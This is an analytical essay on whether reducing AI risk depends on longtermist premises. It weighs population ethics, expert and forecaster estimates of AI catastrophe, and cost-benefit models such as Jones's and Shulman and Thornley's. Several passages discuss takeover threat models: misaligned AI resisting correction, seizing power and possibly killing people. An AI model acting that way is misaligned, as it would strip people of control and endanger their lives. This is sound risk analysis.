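# Does the case for reducing AI risk need longtermist premises?

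## What are longtermist premises, and what might depend on them?

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Philosophers at Oxford developed it alongside effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where money and effort do the most good. *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad 2025) collects much of the recent academic debate. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021) defends a stronger form of the view, that impact on the far future is the most important feature of what we do today. Longtermists were among the first to argue at length that advanced AI might kill or permanently disempower humanity, and their argument often ended by appealing to the trillions of future lives, perhaps many more, that extinction would prevent.

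Many people care little about lives that may never begin. For them, the case for reducing AI risk rests mainly on the danger to people already alive. Whether that danger is enough depends partly on what is being proposed, since a larger research budget needs less justification than a law that lets the police seize a company's computers.

### The steps of the argument

William MacAskill, the philosopher who proposed the word "longtermism" in 2017, summarized the popular case for it in three claims in *What We Owe The Future* (2022): future people matter morally, there could be an enormous number of them, and what we do now can improve their lives. The first claim is close to common sense. Buried waste that poisons a child in 2150 harms her as much as it would harm a child alive today. In his review of the book, the philosopher Krister Bykvist notes that the Swedish constitution already commits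 public institutions to a good environment for future generations.

Estimates of how many future people there could be depend on very uncertain inputs. On the estimates that Greaves and MacAskill adopt, there would be 10¹⁴ (a hundred trillion) future lives if humanity lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, with ten billion lives in each century. Settling the Milky Way would raise the figure to 10³⁶, and digital minds would raise it to 10⁴⁵. The largest scenarios dominate the expected total, since even a 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the galaxy adds 10³² lives to it. Without the galactic numbers, the mammal-species scenario still gives more than ten thousand future lives for every person now alive.

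We can affect future people in two ways. We can change how well they live, for instance by keeping a powerful AI system from locking in bad values permanently, or we can change whether they live at all, by preventing extinction. Bykvist objects that MacAskill's three claims do not show that preventing extinction is important for future people's sake. One can accept that future people count, and so try to improve the lives of those who will exist anyway, without thinking that anyone loses out by never being born. To show that preventing extinction matters for their sake, the longtermist also needs the premise that it is a loss, rather than neutral, when a good life never comes about. MacAskill accepts that this premise is controversial and argues for it separately.

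An impersonal view includes that premise. On such a view, the good lives in an outcome count in its favour, even the lives of people who would otherwise never exist. The simplest version is the total view. *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, defines it as the view that the better of any two outcomes is the one with more total well-being. On a person-affecting view, outcomes are judged by how they affect people who already exist. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan for the idea: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people."

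Derek Parfit, in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, imagined a case in which person-affecting and impersonal views lead to different conclusions. We discover how to live for a thousand years, but in a way that leaves us unable to have children, and everyone chooses the long life. When the last of us dies, human history ends. Nobody alive at the time of the choice is worse off for it, so a person-affecting view gives no ground for complaint, but on an impersonal view the loss could be immense.

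Children who will be born over the next few years are hard to place in this division. Merely future people are those who do not yet exist and may never exist, depending on what we do now, and it is unclear whether a girl due in 2030 is one of them. "Person-affecting" describes a family of views, which Thornley distinguishes by whom they set aside as "extra". Presentists set aside everyone not yet alive, including the girl. Necessitarians set aside only those whose existence depends on the choice at hand, so they count her if she will be born whatever we decide. However, as Bostrom (2003) notes in a footnote to *Astronomical Waste*, any act with a significant effect on the future will change which sperm fertilises which egg, and so which people come to exist. Necessitarians would therefore set aside most of the people alive a century from now, since few of them would have existed regardless.

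The presentist line has its own problems. *Common-sense cases where "hypothetical future people" matter* gives the example of a government deciding whether to pay for a project that would help the residents of a floodplain in 2042. The project is hard to justify if people not yet born count for nothing. Similarly, an AI catastrophe in 2040 would kill a child born in 2030 like anyone else. So the present-generation case for reducing AI risk, which counts only the interests of people alive today, leaves out deaths that almost everybody would want to include. It therefore underestimates the value of reducing the risk, especially if the catastrophe would come later.

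### Why the premise matters

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This definition is close to the one in Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020). Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, lists three forms besides extinction, in which humanity stagnates for good, reaches advanced technology in a hopelessly flawed way, or makes a good start with that technology but later ruins its prospects. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, also use the term "global catastrophe" for an event that kills at least 5 billion people. A war that killed that many people and left survivors who rebuilt over the following millennia would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one.

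One line of algebra is enough to show where merely future people enter:

value of a cut in risk = Δp × (L + F)

Here Δp is the amount by which some measure lowers the probability of the catastrophe, L is what living people would lose in it, and F is what future people would lose. F includes the good lives that would never begin, but on a person-affecting view those lives add nothing to it. If we count only people alive today, F is zero.

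Bostrom calculates that if Earth alone could support 10¹⁶ more human lives, cutting existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives in expectation. If F is zero and L is eight billion deaths, the same cut is worth 80 lives, and the reason to act goes from overwhelming to roughly as strong as the case for a good road-safety scheme. But a measure that lowers the risk by a full percentage point is worth 80 million lives counting only people alive now, so the case for it doesn't need a theory about future people. The smaller the cut in risk that a given sum can buy, the more the argument depends on F.

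A disaster can also affect L and F to very different degrees. Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. If only L matters, nearly all of the harm lies between peace and the 99% war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war, because only extinction destroys the rest of history. An AI system that killed nobody but fixed a mediocre social order in place forever would cause a modest L and possibly an enormous F.

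The formula leaves out the burdens the measure places on living people, whether taxes, lost liberty or delayed benefits from AI. These have to be subtracted separately, and they are much larger relative to the benefits when F is zero.

### Four claims

Someone who calls AI risk important may mean that the danger is grave, that society should spend more on reducing it, that this work should come before other causes, or that the danger justifies coercion. People often switch between these four claims, though each needs different support. Coercion here means a rule or act backed by penalties or force, such as a licence requirement, a ban or the seizure of hardware.

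Whether the danger is grave depends on the probability of the catastrophe and on L. A 5% chance that everybody dies is grave even if nobody can do anything about it. But the case for spending more requires measures that achieve a large enough Δp for their cost. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments have many such measures available even if future generations do not matter at all.

The claim that reducing AI risk should take priority over other causes is harder to support, because it requires a comparison. On the person-affecting view, saving a life from extinction counts no more than saving one from malaria. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that if nobody alive expects to live long enough to enjoy a spacefaring future, sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each living person, a disaster of roughly the same order as world poverty, hunger and disease. Reducing the risk would then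 be "a very important but not completely dominating concern". Similarly, in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (2022), Eli Lifland roughly estimated that, counting only current lives, work on existential risk is about as cost-effective as the best near-term charity. He concluded that a strong preference for that work depends either on caring about future people or on debatable claims about how easily the risk can be reduced and how much animals matter.

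Including F in the sum is almost enough by itself to establish priority. Thornley gives the example of a donor with $4,500. Giving the money to a malaria charity saves one child, who goes on to live 70 good years. Giving it to a group that works on nuclear risk raises humanity's chance of surviving the century by one in ten quadrillion. If survival means 10¹⁷ further lives, the second gift is worth ten lives in expectation, or 700 years. Shulman and Thornley see the strength of this argument as a defect when it is meant for governments. They say it "overshoots" because a government that followed it would impose extreme burdens on its citizens for minuscule reductions in risk, which voters would not accept.

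No version of the formula covers whether coercion is permissible. People may not force an outcome on others just because it would be better. Greaves and MacAskill give separate theses about which options are best and about what we ought to do. Bykvist reports that MacAskill thinks we should never violate rights for the greater good, so a longtermist can think F is enormous and still refuse to coerce anyone. But someone who sets F at zero may well support using force to protect living people from a serious threat. The premise about future people is therefore less closely related to permission to use force than either side of the public argument tends to assume.

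### How AI risk became a longtermist cause

The association goes back at least to Bostrom's 2003 paper. He calculated that every second of delay in settling the nearby universe forgoes more than ten trillion potential lives, but argued that safety should come before speed, because reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. AI had only a small part in that paper. By 2013 Bostrom listed machine intelligence, along with advanced biotechnology and nanotechnology, among the likely sources of significant existential risk, and proposed a rule of thumb that altruists should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. But a short, rarely quoted section of the same paper gives reasons to care that do not depend on the welfare of future people, so even in the founding texts concern about existential risk was not strictly tied to longtermism.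 For example, extinction would frustrate strong preferences that people now have, and it would betray a duty to hand on what our ancestors left us.

Ord then gave AI the largest share of the danger. Shulman and Thornley report that he put the existential risk over the next century at 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 0.1% from nuclear war. By the time MacAskill's book appeared in 2022, funders with names like the Long-Term Future Fund were paying for work on such risks, and outsiders could reasonably conclude that AI risk was a longtermist concern.

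Some critics rejected both longtermism and concern about existential risk. Phil Torres's essay *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"*, which was circulating by January 2022, called the outlook a secular religion that serves the preferences of elites. *The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* (2024), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, treated the fear of superintelligent AI as an outgrowth of longtermist philosophy. It mainly objected that longtermists use a discount rate of zero, which counts later effects as much as earlier ones, and so fixate on a worst case in the very far future.

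This argument has some force against F but very little against L. A discount rate of 3% a year reduces a loss a thousand years away to practically nothing, but it leaves more than half of a loss twenty years away, which is closer to the time scale that people who fear AI have in mind. CEPS also objected that halting AI would sacrifice benefits in medicine and climate policy. That is a serious point about living people's interests, and it doesn't depend on longtermism.

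### Attempts to separate the two

The best-known attempt to separate the two ideas came from inside the movement, in the blogger Scott Alexander's *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022). He cited a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that put the chance of transformative AI at 10% by 2031 and 50% by 2052. On those dates, he wrote, anyone under about 50 should see that unaligned AI, whose goals conflict with ours, might kill "you and everyone you know". He therefore questioned why advocates should begin by asking people to care about the year 30,000.

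Alexander constructed a case in which the two outlooks lead to different choices. One option is certain to lift a billion people out of poverty, and the other has a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all 10 billion people then alive. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, someone who counts only the living will value both options equally, at 100 million lives each, while a longtermist will prefer the chance to prevent the war. But Alexander thought such choices almost never arise. Cutting the risk of apocalypse by one in a million saves about 7,000 present lives in expectation. A good global health charity could save that many for $30 million, and he doubted that anyone with $30 million to spend on existential risk would achieve so little. That is an empirical judgment, and Lifland's estimates suggest that the comparison is closer than Alexander implied.

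Other writers made the same argument. In *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*, a post on his newsletter Slow Boring, the journalist Matthew Yglesias compares AI risk to a newly discovered malaria parasite that was likely to wipe out humanity within our lifetimes. The discoverer would have to convince people that the parasite was real, but would not need to change their moral philosophy. In reply to Lifland, Yglesias called the whole idea of prioritising "a little bit fake", since most people soon run out of useful things to do about AI and can give to malaria charities as well. That is a fair point for a columnist to make, but it applies less well to a foundation that has to divide a fixed budget. Herd (2024), in *Humanity isn't remotely longtermist*, added that in his own conversations, people who say that AI would not kill anyone often turn out to mean that they do not expect human-level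 AI in their lifetimes.

MacAskill replied to Alexander in a comment under the post. He agreed that a sane world would do far more about global catastrophic risk "even if everyone only cared about the next 20 years", but he called the agreement between the two outlooks fragile. He was particularly worried about people who recognize how much AI matters but care only about the present generation. They might notice how much they could personally gain from AI, up to "a digital immortality of bliss", judge the risk small by comparison, and want the technology sooner.

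## How great is the danger to people alive today?

The people MacAskill worried about need to know how likely an AI catastrophe is, when it might come and what share of people it would kill before they can weigh the risk from AI against what they might gain from it. A catastrophe in 2150 would kill almost nobody alive now, and a takeover could harm people without killing anyone. A person's chance of dying in a catastrophe is roughly the probability that it happens in her lifetime, multiplied by the share of people it would kill.

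*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists well-known researchers' estimates of the probability of "doom" from AI, which range from about 10% to 99.9%. Many such estimates have no time frame, and "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or existential catastrophe in general. The list gives 46% for Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026. That was his probability that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. He gave 20% for most humans dying in those ten years, and 11% for most humans dying because of an AI takeover.

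*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) describes two ways in which AI might kill on a large scale. The first is that people could use it to make weapons that used to require expert knowledge, especially new pathogens. These weapons could kill millions or billions of people even if no AI took power. The second is that an AI system could end up with goals that conflict with ours. Staying switched on and gathering resources help with almost any goal, so a system whose designers specified the wrong goal may resist correction, and a sufficiently capable system may succeed. An AI that took power this way could still leave most people alive.

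### Would an AI takeover kill everyone?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI completely indifferent to people would kill them. His reasons are that the biosphere contains energy the AI could use, that capturing the sun's output would freeze the Earth, and that people left alive might build a rival AI. An AI that cared about us might spare us, but Soares thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals we intend.

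Christiano replied in a comment that the chance of a takeover involving billions of deaths is more like 50% than 99%. He guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone, so even a tiny preference for keeping people alive could outweigh the gain. A trillionth of humanity's resources would be about $100 a year, and humanity already spends far more than that on things most people barely care about. He thought people were more likely to die because powerful AI systems were at war with one another, or because a weaker AI could not be sure of winning without killing them.

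In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates how many people would die if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power. If the AIs had no motive to keep people alive, their industrial expansion would probably kill everyone as a by-product, for instance by boiling the oceans. Sparing people would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and Greenblatt puts about 70% on the AIs having a small motive to spare them that is strong enough to do so. A small motive would protect people much less during the takeover itself, when killing them might help the AIs win. Overall, he estimates a 25% chance of extinction and, if humanity survives, deaths among about 35% of people. Together, these estimates imply that such a takeover would kill about half of the people now living, in expectation.

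Greenblatt says these are guesses, and one reader of his post put the chance that a misaligned AI would care about us even slightly at no more than 10–15%. His definitions are also unusual. He counts extinction up to 300 years after the takeover, which could be too late to affect anyone alive today, and he counts drastic changes to a person's mind without consent as "death". But if he is roughly right, a 10% risk of takeover within our lifetimes means about a 5% risk of death.

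Neither Christiano nor Greenblatt thinks that the exact share of people who would die in a takeover should change anyone's priorities much. Soares says he has given it little thought because he mostly cares about making the future of the universe wonderful, which is a reasonable position for a longtermist. Another commenter objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies, so it would be deceptive to tell them that death is nearly certain if it isn't. For the case based on people alive today, the share who die matters as much as the probability of takeover, because halving either halves the expected deaths. Survivors would still have lost control over their lives, but nobody has a good way of comparing that loss with death.

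### Surveys and forecasts

The older estimates are hard to convert into a risk of death. Ord's 10% for the next century covers every kind of existential catastrophe, and most people alive today will not see the end of that century. The best-known survey of AI researchers has a similar problem. In 2023, Katja Grace's team wrote to about 20,000 authors who had published in six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median probability they gave for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Only about a quarter of the respondents saw a version with a time limit, which was a hundred years.

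The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) comes much closer to what the present-generation case needs. In May and June 2026, the institute asked AI experts, superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) and members of the public how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. They answered for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, AI can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The table gives the median expert's answers. Its last column multiplies the forecast for 2050 by 10% and 100%, the smallest and largest shares of people that such a catastrophe could kill.

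| AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | One person's risk of death by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% | 0.1% to 1% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% | 0.5% to 5% |

The slow world already looks unlikely. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes great leaps in one year in AI's autonomy, skill at cyberattacks and ability to speed up AI research. The rapid row may be too high, because it makes the much stronger assumption that robots will be able to do any physical job by 2030. Even so, the last column depends more on the death toll than on the pace of progress. Moving from the slow row to the rapid one multiplies a person's risk by five, while the top of each range is ten times the bottom, because the question did not ask how many people would die beyond the first 10%.

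A larger study produced more alarming percentages, but they are less informative about an individual's risk. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over three rounds, and showed them one another's reasoning between rounds. Assuming organisations and governments carry on as they are, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years, and gave AI systems with dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance. But "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democracy or privacy. If each such catastrophe killed a million people, a 21.5% chance of one would give a person about a 1 in 38,000 risk of dying in it. The true risk could be much higher, but we can't work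 out from the study how much higher.

People inside the AI companies have given much higher estimates of the chance of death. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and accused the leading developers of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed with him that AI could kill all humans. Hubinger put the chance at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade" (Fortune, 2026). Taken literally, this gives each of us more than a 10% chance of being killed by AI in the next ten years. Most such figures don't include both a date and a death toll, as his does. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" without specifying either.

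The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that Hubinger was giving a personal estimate, not a company forecast, and that nobody can measure the probability of an unprecedented event. Axios adds that a 10% estimate from inside a lab can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. This uncertainty is a reason to distrust the exact figure, but it is hardly reassuring, because someone who has no idea whether a new type of aircraft will crash should not board it.

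### One person's chance of death

Suppose there is a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe in the next 20 years and that it would kill 80% of people. Someone who would otherwise live through those years then has a 0.05 × 0.8 = 4% chance of being killed.

Road accidents kill about 40,000 Americans a year, or roughly 12 in every 100,000. Over 20 years that comes to about 0.24%, so the AI risk in this example is about 17 times greater. A 20-year-old American has roughly a 2% chance of dying from all ordinary causes before she is 40, so AI would be a greater danger to her than everything else combined. But about two in three 70-year-olds will die of ordinary causes within 20 years, often before the AI catastrophe would have happened, which lowers a 70-year-old's chance of being killed by AI to about 3%.

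The deaths also differ in how many years of life they take away. In the post *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk*, the pseudonymous AISafetyIsNotLongtermist notes that someone who avoids dying of Alzheimer's will soon die of something else, while a young person who avoids being killed by a bus probably has another 60 years. If the catastrophe comes on average halfway through the period, the risk in my example reduces the 20-year-old's life expectancy by about two years and the 70-year-old's by about three months. The same writer concedes that this gives hardly anyone a selfish reason to work on AI safety, since one person's work has a minuscule effect on the risk.

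### Reasons for much lower figures

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, sceptics of the danger, argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that an AI wouldn't kill us because it would need people to mine metals, run power plants and build chips. To do without us, it would first need a fully automated economy. Building one would take a long time, partly because robotics advances more slowly than software, and each major step would give people a chance to intervene.

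This is a good argument against sudden extinction in the next few years. It is weaker over two or three decades, because companies have strong commercial reasons to automate those industries whether or not any AI wants them to. The argument also depends on people using the chances they get. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's respondents expected early disasters to lead to protective rules before a catastrophe could kill 10% of humanity, but optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves less time to adapt. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues rated a competitive race between developers or states as severe a risk as dangerous capabilities, and people in a race tend to ignore warnings.

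Richards and colleagues dispute the risk of extinction by a rogue superintelligence, but they accept that the misuse of AI could kill people on a massive scale. If only living people count, a pandemic that kills half of humanity is half as bad as extinction, so their argument doesn't address a large part of the present-generation case for reducing AI risk.

They also compare concern about extinction to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite penalty outweighs everything else, however unlikely it is. The comparison has some force against arguments that multiply tiny probabilities by astronomical numbers of future lives, but very little against an argument that counts only the eight billion people now alive. Their deaths would be a finite loss, so the expected loss is negligible if the probability is small enough.

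Other sceptics expect a superintelligent AI to treat us decently. Swoboda and colleagues quote the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who doubts that such a system would fail to care about our values. Greenblatt partly agrees. He thinks the AIs would more likely than not have some motive to spare us, but he still expects about half of us to die if they take over. Mitchell's argument supports a very low estimate of the danger only if the AI would care enough about people not to kill them even when killing them would help it gain or keep power.

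Concerned researchers may be more willing to respond to the surveys, and in 2023 only 15% of those invited did. AI Impacts replies that the invitation did not mention risk, that about 95% of those who started the survey finished it, and that respondents who had thought little about the subject gave the same median of 5%. I find this a convincing defence of the sample, but it doesn't show that AI researchers are good at predicting catastrophes, and Grace says there is little reason to think the forecasts highly reliable. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also reports the complaint that speculative scenarios distract society from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. This complaint is about which problems should come first, not how likely the scenarios are.

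The lowest serious estimates come from superforecasters. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting project, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2050 at only 0.03%, but they gave a 0.73% chance to an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by then. Even if such a catastrophe killed only a tenth, that chance would add about 0.07 percentage points to each person's risk of death, more than twice as much as the chance of extinction adds. By the superforecasters' estimates, then, most of the danger to people alive today may come from catastrophes that humanity survives.

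### How much depends on the number

If an AI catastrophe would kill 80% of people, a 0.3% chance of one over 20 years would make AI about as dangerous to the average American as traffic. Covid-19 offers a similar benchmark. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, puts its mortality at roughly 0.3% and notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response, although he doubts that this was the ideal amount. So even if the 5% in my example were ten times too high, the danger would still be grave by the standards we apply to other risks, though it would not be at the superforecasters' 0.03%, which covers only extinction.

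The case for spending more also holds up fairly well under lower estimates of the danger. Jones finds that spending large sums can be worthwhile at a risk of 1% or even 0.5%, but not if the risk is low and the ways of reducing it are ineffective. The claim that AI should come before other causes depends much more on the estimates. Lifland's put work on existential risk about level with the best near-term charities, so someone who thinks the probability is half as high, or who accepts Greenblatt's estimate that only half of us would die, might reasonably give to the charities instead.

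## Does cost-benefit analysis limited to living people justify large spending?

Governments decide how much to spend on saving lives when they set rules for car seats or drinking water. They often use cost-benefit analysis, which compares a policy's costs and benefits in money and values the benefits by what people would pay for them. If this method supports large spending on AI safety even when it counts only people alive today, the claim that society should spend more doesn't need a premise about future generations.

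### The value of a statistical life

Agencies compare deaths with dollars by using the value of a statistical life, the total that a large group would pay for small cuts in risk that save one life on average. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), gives an example in which 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 each to lower their risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The value of a statistical life is therefore $10 million, which is different from the amount any one person would pay to escape certain death.

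Economists get such figures by asking people or by observing their choices, most often at work. If workers accept an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each year in return for $1,000 more pay, then 10,000 of them together receive an extra $10 million, and the added risk can be expected to kill one of them. EPA (2024) combines 26 estimates, 21 of them from the labour market, into a central figure of $10.7 million in 2022 dollars. The underlying studies date from 1974 to 1991, and their estimates range from $1.3 million to $30 million. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million for 2025. The usual round figure of $10 million is thus a reasonable but imprecise convention.

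The method has recently lost some official support. EPA has stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone. Arnold & Porter's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) traces the dispute over this change to a January 2026 rule on gas turbines. The law professor Caroline Cecot argues in The Regulatory Review's *Benefit-Cost Analysis Under Threat* that the change will make protective rules look less worthwhile, because their costs are still counted in dollars. It also makes a government less likely to act on a cost-benefit argument about AI, but does not affect whether the argument is right.

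### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, which they expect to cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They estimate that the package would lower the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Such a catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion people out of a world population of less than 9 billion, so they give each American at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying if one happens.

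| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in each American's risk of death | 0.1 points × 5/9 | about 0.055 points |
| American lives saved in expectation | 0.055% × 330 million | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million per life | 181,500 × $7 million | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after discounting at 7% a year | $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ | $646 billion |
| Part that goes to Americans alive in 2025 | 80% of $646 billion | $517 billion |

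The last step relies on population projections, according to which about 80% of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would belong to people already alive in 2025. The value of those life-years alone exceeds the $400 billion cost.

Most of the choices in the table make the package look worse. The value of $7 million per life was the bottom of the Transportation Department's range for 2021, and 7% was the highest discount rate that federal guidance prescribed. Shulman and Thornley also assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and that the benefits arrive only at the end of the decade, and leave out everyone who lives abroad. With their preferred estimate of a 0.5-percentage-point cut in risk, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

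The estimated risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points is a judgment. To support it, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that fit our evidence about the present one, and suggest that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand of them. They put the total risk for the decade at about 1.85%, so the package would have to remove about a twentieth of it. That reduction seems modest for $400 billion, but the estimate is for the whole package, so we can learn little from it about AI.

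### What the AI money has to achieve

Shulman and Thornley list $319.6 billion of costs before rounding up. Almost $300 billion of that is for biosecurity, and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. They argue that the pandemic measures would be worth their cost just for preventing pandemics like Covid-19, which by one estimate cost the United States $16 trillion. On that estimate, lowering the yearly chance of such a pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures would cost per year. So the package could pass a cost-benefit test even if the AI spending achieved nothing.

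The AI spending therefore needs a separate test. If reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $517 billion to Americans alive today, spending $10 billion breaks even if it reduces the risk by about 0.002 points, or 1 in 50,000. That would save about 3,500 American lives in expectation. Ord's estimate of a 10% risk over a century is about 1% per decade, so the programme would have to remove roughly one five-hundredth of the risk to break even.

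The programme also has a fair chance of passing a cost-benefit test on much lower risk estimates. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 0.73%. If such a catastrophe would kill only a tenth, and the risk is spread evenly over the period, the programme would have to remove about 4% of the decade's risk to pass. A sceptic could doubt that it would, but people can think it worth trying without believing that catastrophe is likely or caring about the distant future.

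However, $10 billion over ten years is not large spending, since it comes to only about $3 per American per year. Passing a cost-benefit test also doesn't make AI safety a better use of money than other causes. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) notes that the best global health charities save a life for about $5,000. If we include foreigners and leave discounting aside, an AI programme that only just breaks even for Americans would save about 97,000 lives, at roughly $100,000 each. To match the charities, it would have to cut the risk by 0.04 percentage points, 20 times as much. A programme that cut the risk by 0.01 points would be a good use of American taxes, but a donor who counts all living people equally would do better to give to the charities.

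### Jones's model

Jones asks how much of its income a country should spend on reducing AI's existential risk. He imagines a representative person who has an income y and divides it between consumption, c, and safety, x. At the end of a period of about ten years she faces a single risk of extinction, δ(x), which falls as she spends more. If she survives, she gets V, the value of the rest of her life, which she discounts by a factor β. She chooses x to maximise

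u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is the well-being she gets from consumption now. At the best level of spending, one more dollar does her as much good in safety as in consumption:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

The left side is the well-being she loses by consuming a dollar less. The right side is the reduction in extinction risk that the dollar buys, multiplied by V, the value of surviving. V includes only her own life, so future people don't affect her choice.

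Jones rearranges this condition to give s, the share of income that should go to safety:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × (value of life ÷ consumption)

The first factor, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones thinks it is at least 0.01. He assumes the risk is 1%, and divides the value of a life, $10 million, by the average American's yearly consumption of $56,000 to get about 180. Multiplying the three gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8% of GDP.

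This is only a first estimate, because η depends on how much people spend, so Jones builds a fuller model. In its baseline, spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk, and a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. So, as Jones put it in a later talk, a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Even with such weak returns, he finds that the best course is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%.

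Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk (0% to 2%), the value of a life ($5 million to $15 million), the effectiveness of spending and the time until the danger arrives. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, and was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones said the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". One per cent of GDP would be more than $310 billion a year.

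These results give no weight to future generations. When Jones adds one future generation as large as the present population, optimal spending in his baseline rises from 15.8% to 29.5%. On his figures, then, spending is justified even without counting future people.

### When the best amount is zero

Optimal spending is zero if even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. In Jones's model, it falls from 15.8% to zero if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, or if spending is a fifth as effective as in the baseline.

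But the baseline fails this test. It assumes that spending a year's GDP, about $86,000 per person, cuts each person's risk of death by 0.25 percentage points. At $10 million per life, that cut is worth only $25,000. The first dollars return slightly more than the average, but still only about 40 cents each, so a person who cared only about her own life should spend nothing.

The discrepancy appears to come from mismatched units. One unit of income in Jones's equations is ten years of GDP, and a $10 million life is worth about 18 times what an American consumes in ten years. Jones instead enters 180, the ratio for a single year, which amounts to valuing a life at $100 million. The same mismatch shows up when he values removing all the removable risk at 60% of one year's GDP, since spending 15.8% of GDP a year for a decade costs 158% of one year's GDP.

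The next table gives the optimum when both quantities use the same units and everything else in the model stays as it was.

| Assumptions | Jones's optimum, per year | With matching units |
|---|---|---|
| 1% risk, living people only | 15.8% of GDP | zero |
| 2% risk, living people only | 23.2% | zero |
| 1% risk, plus one future generation | 29.5% | about 5% |
| 5% risk, living people only | not reported | about 8% |

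By a rough recalculation, optimal spending would be zero in more than four-fifths of the simulations instead of a third. If the risk could be anything up to 10%, a range that Jones also tries, roughly half of the simulations would still favour some spending. His 1.8% figure is a share of a single year's consumption, about $1,000 per person or $340 billion in all, so spreading it over a decade gives $34 billion a year.

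This undercuts Jones's finding that a risk of 1% or even 0.5% can justify spending several per cent of GDP every year for the sake of living people alone. The corrected baseline justifies no spending unless either the risk or the effect of each dollar is about two and a half times as large. Neither is implausible, since the median AI researcher gave at least a 5% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, although over a longer period or with no period specified.

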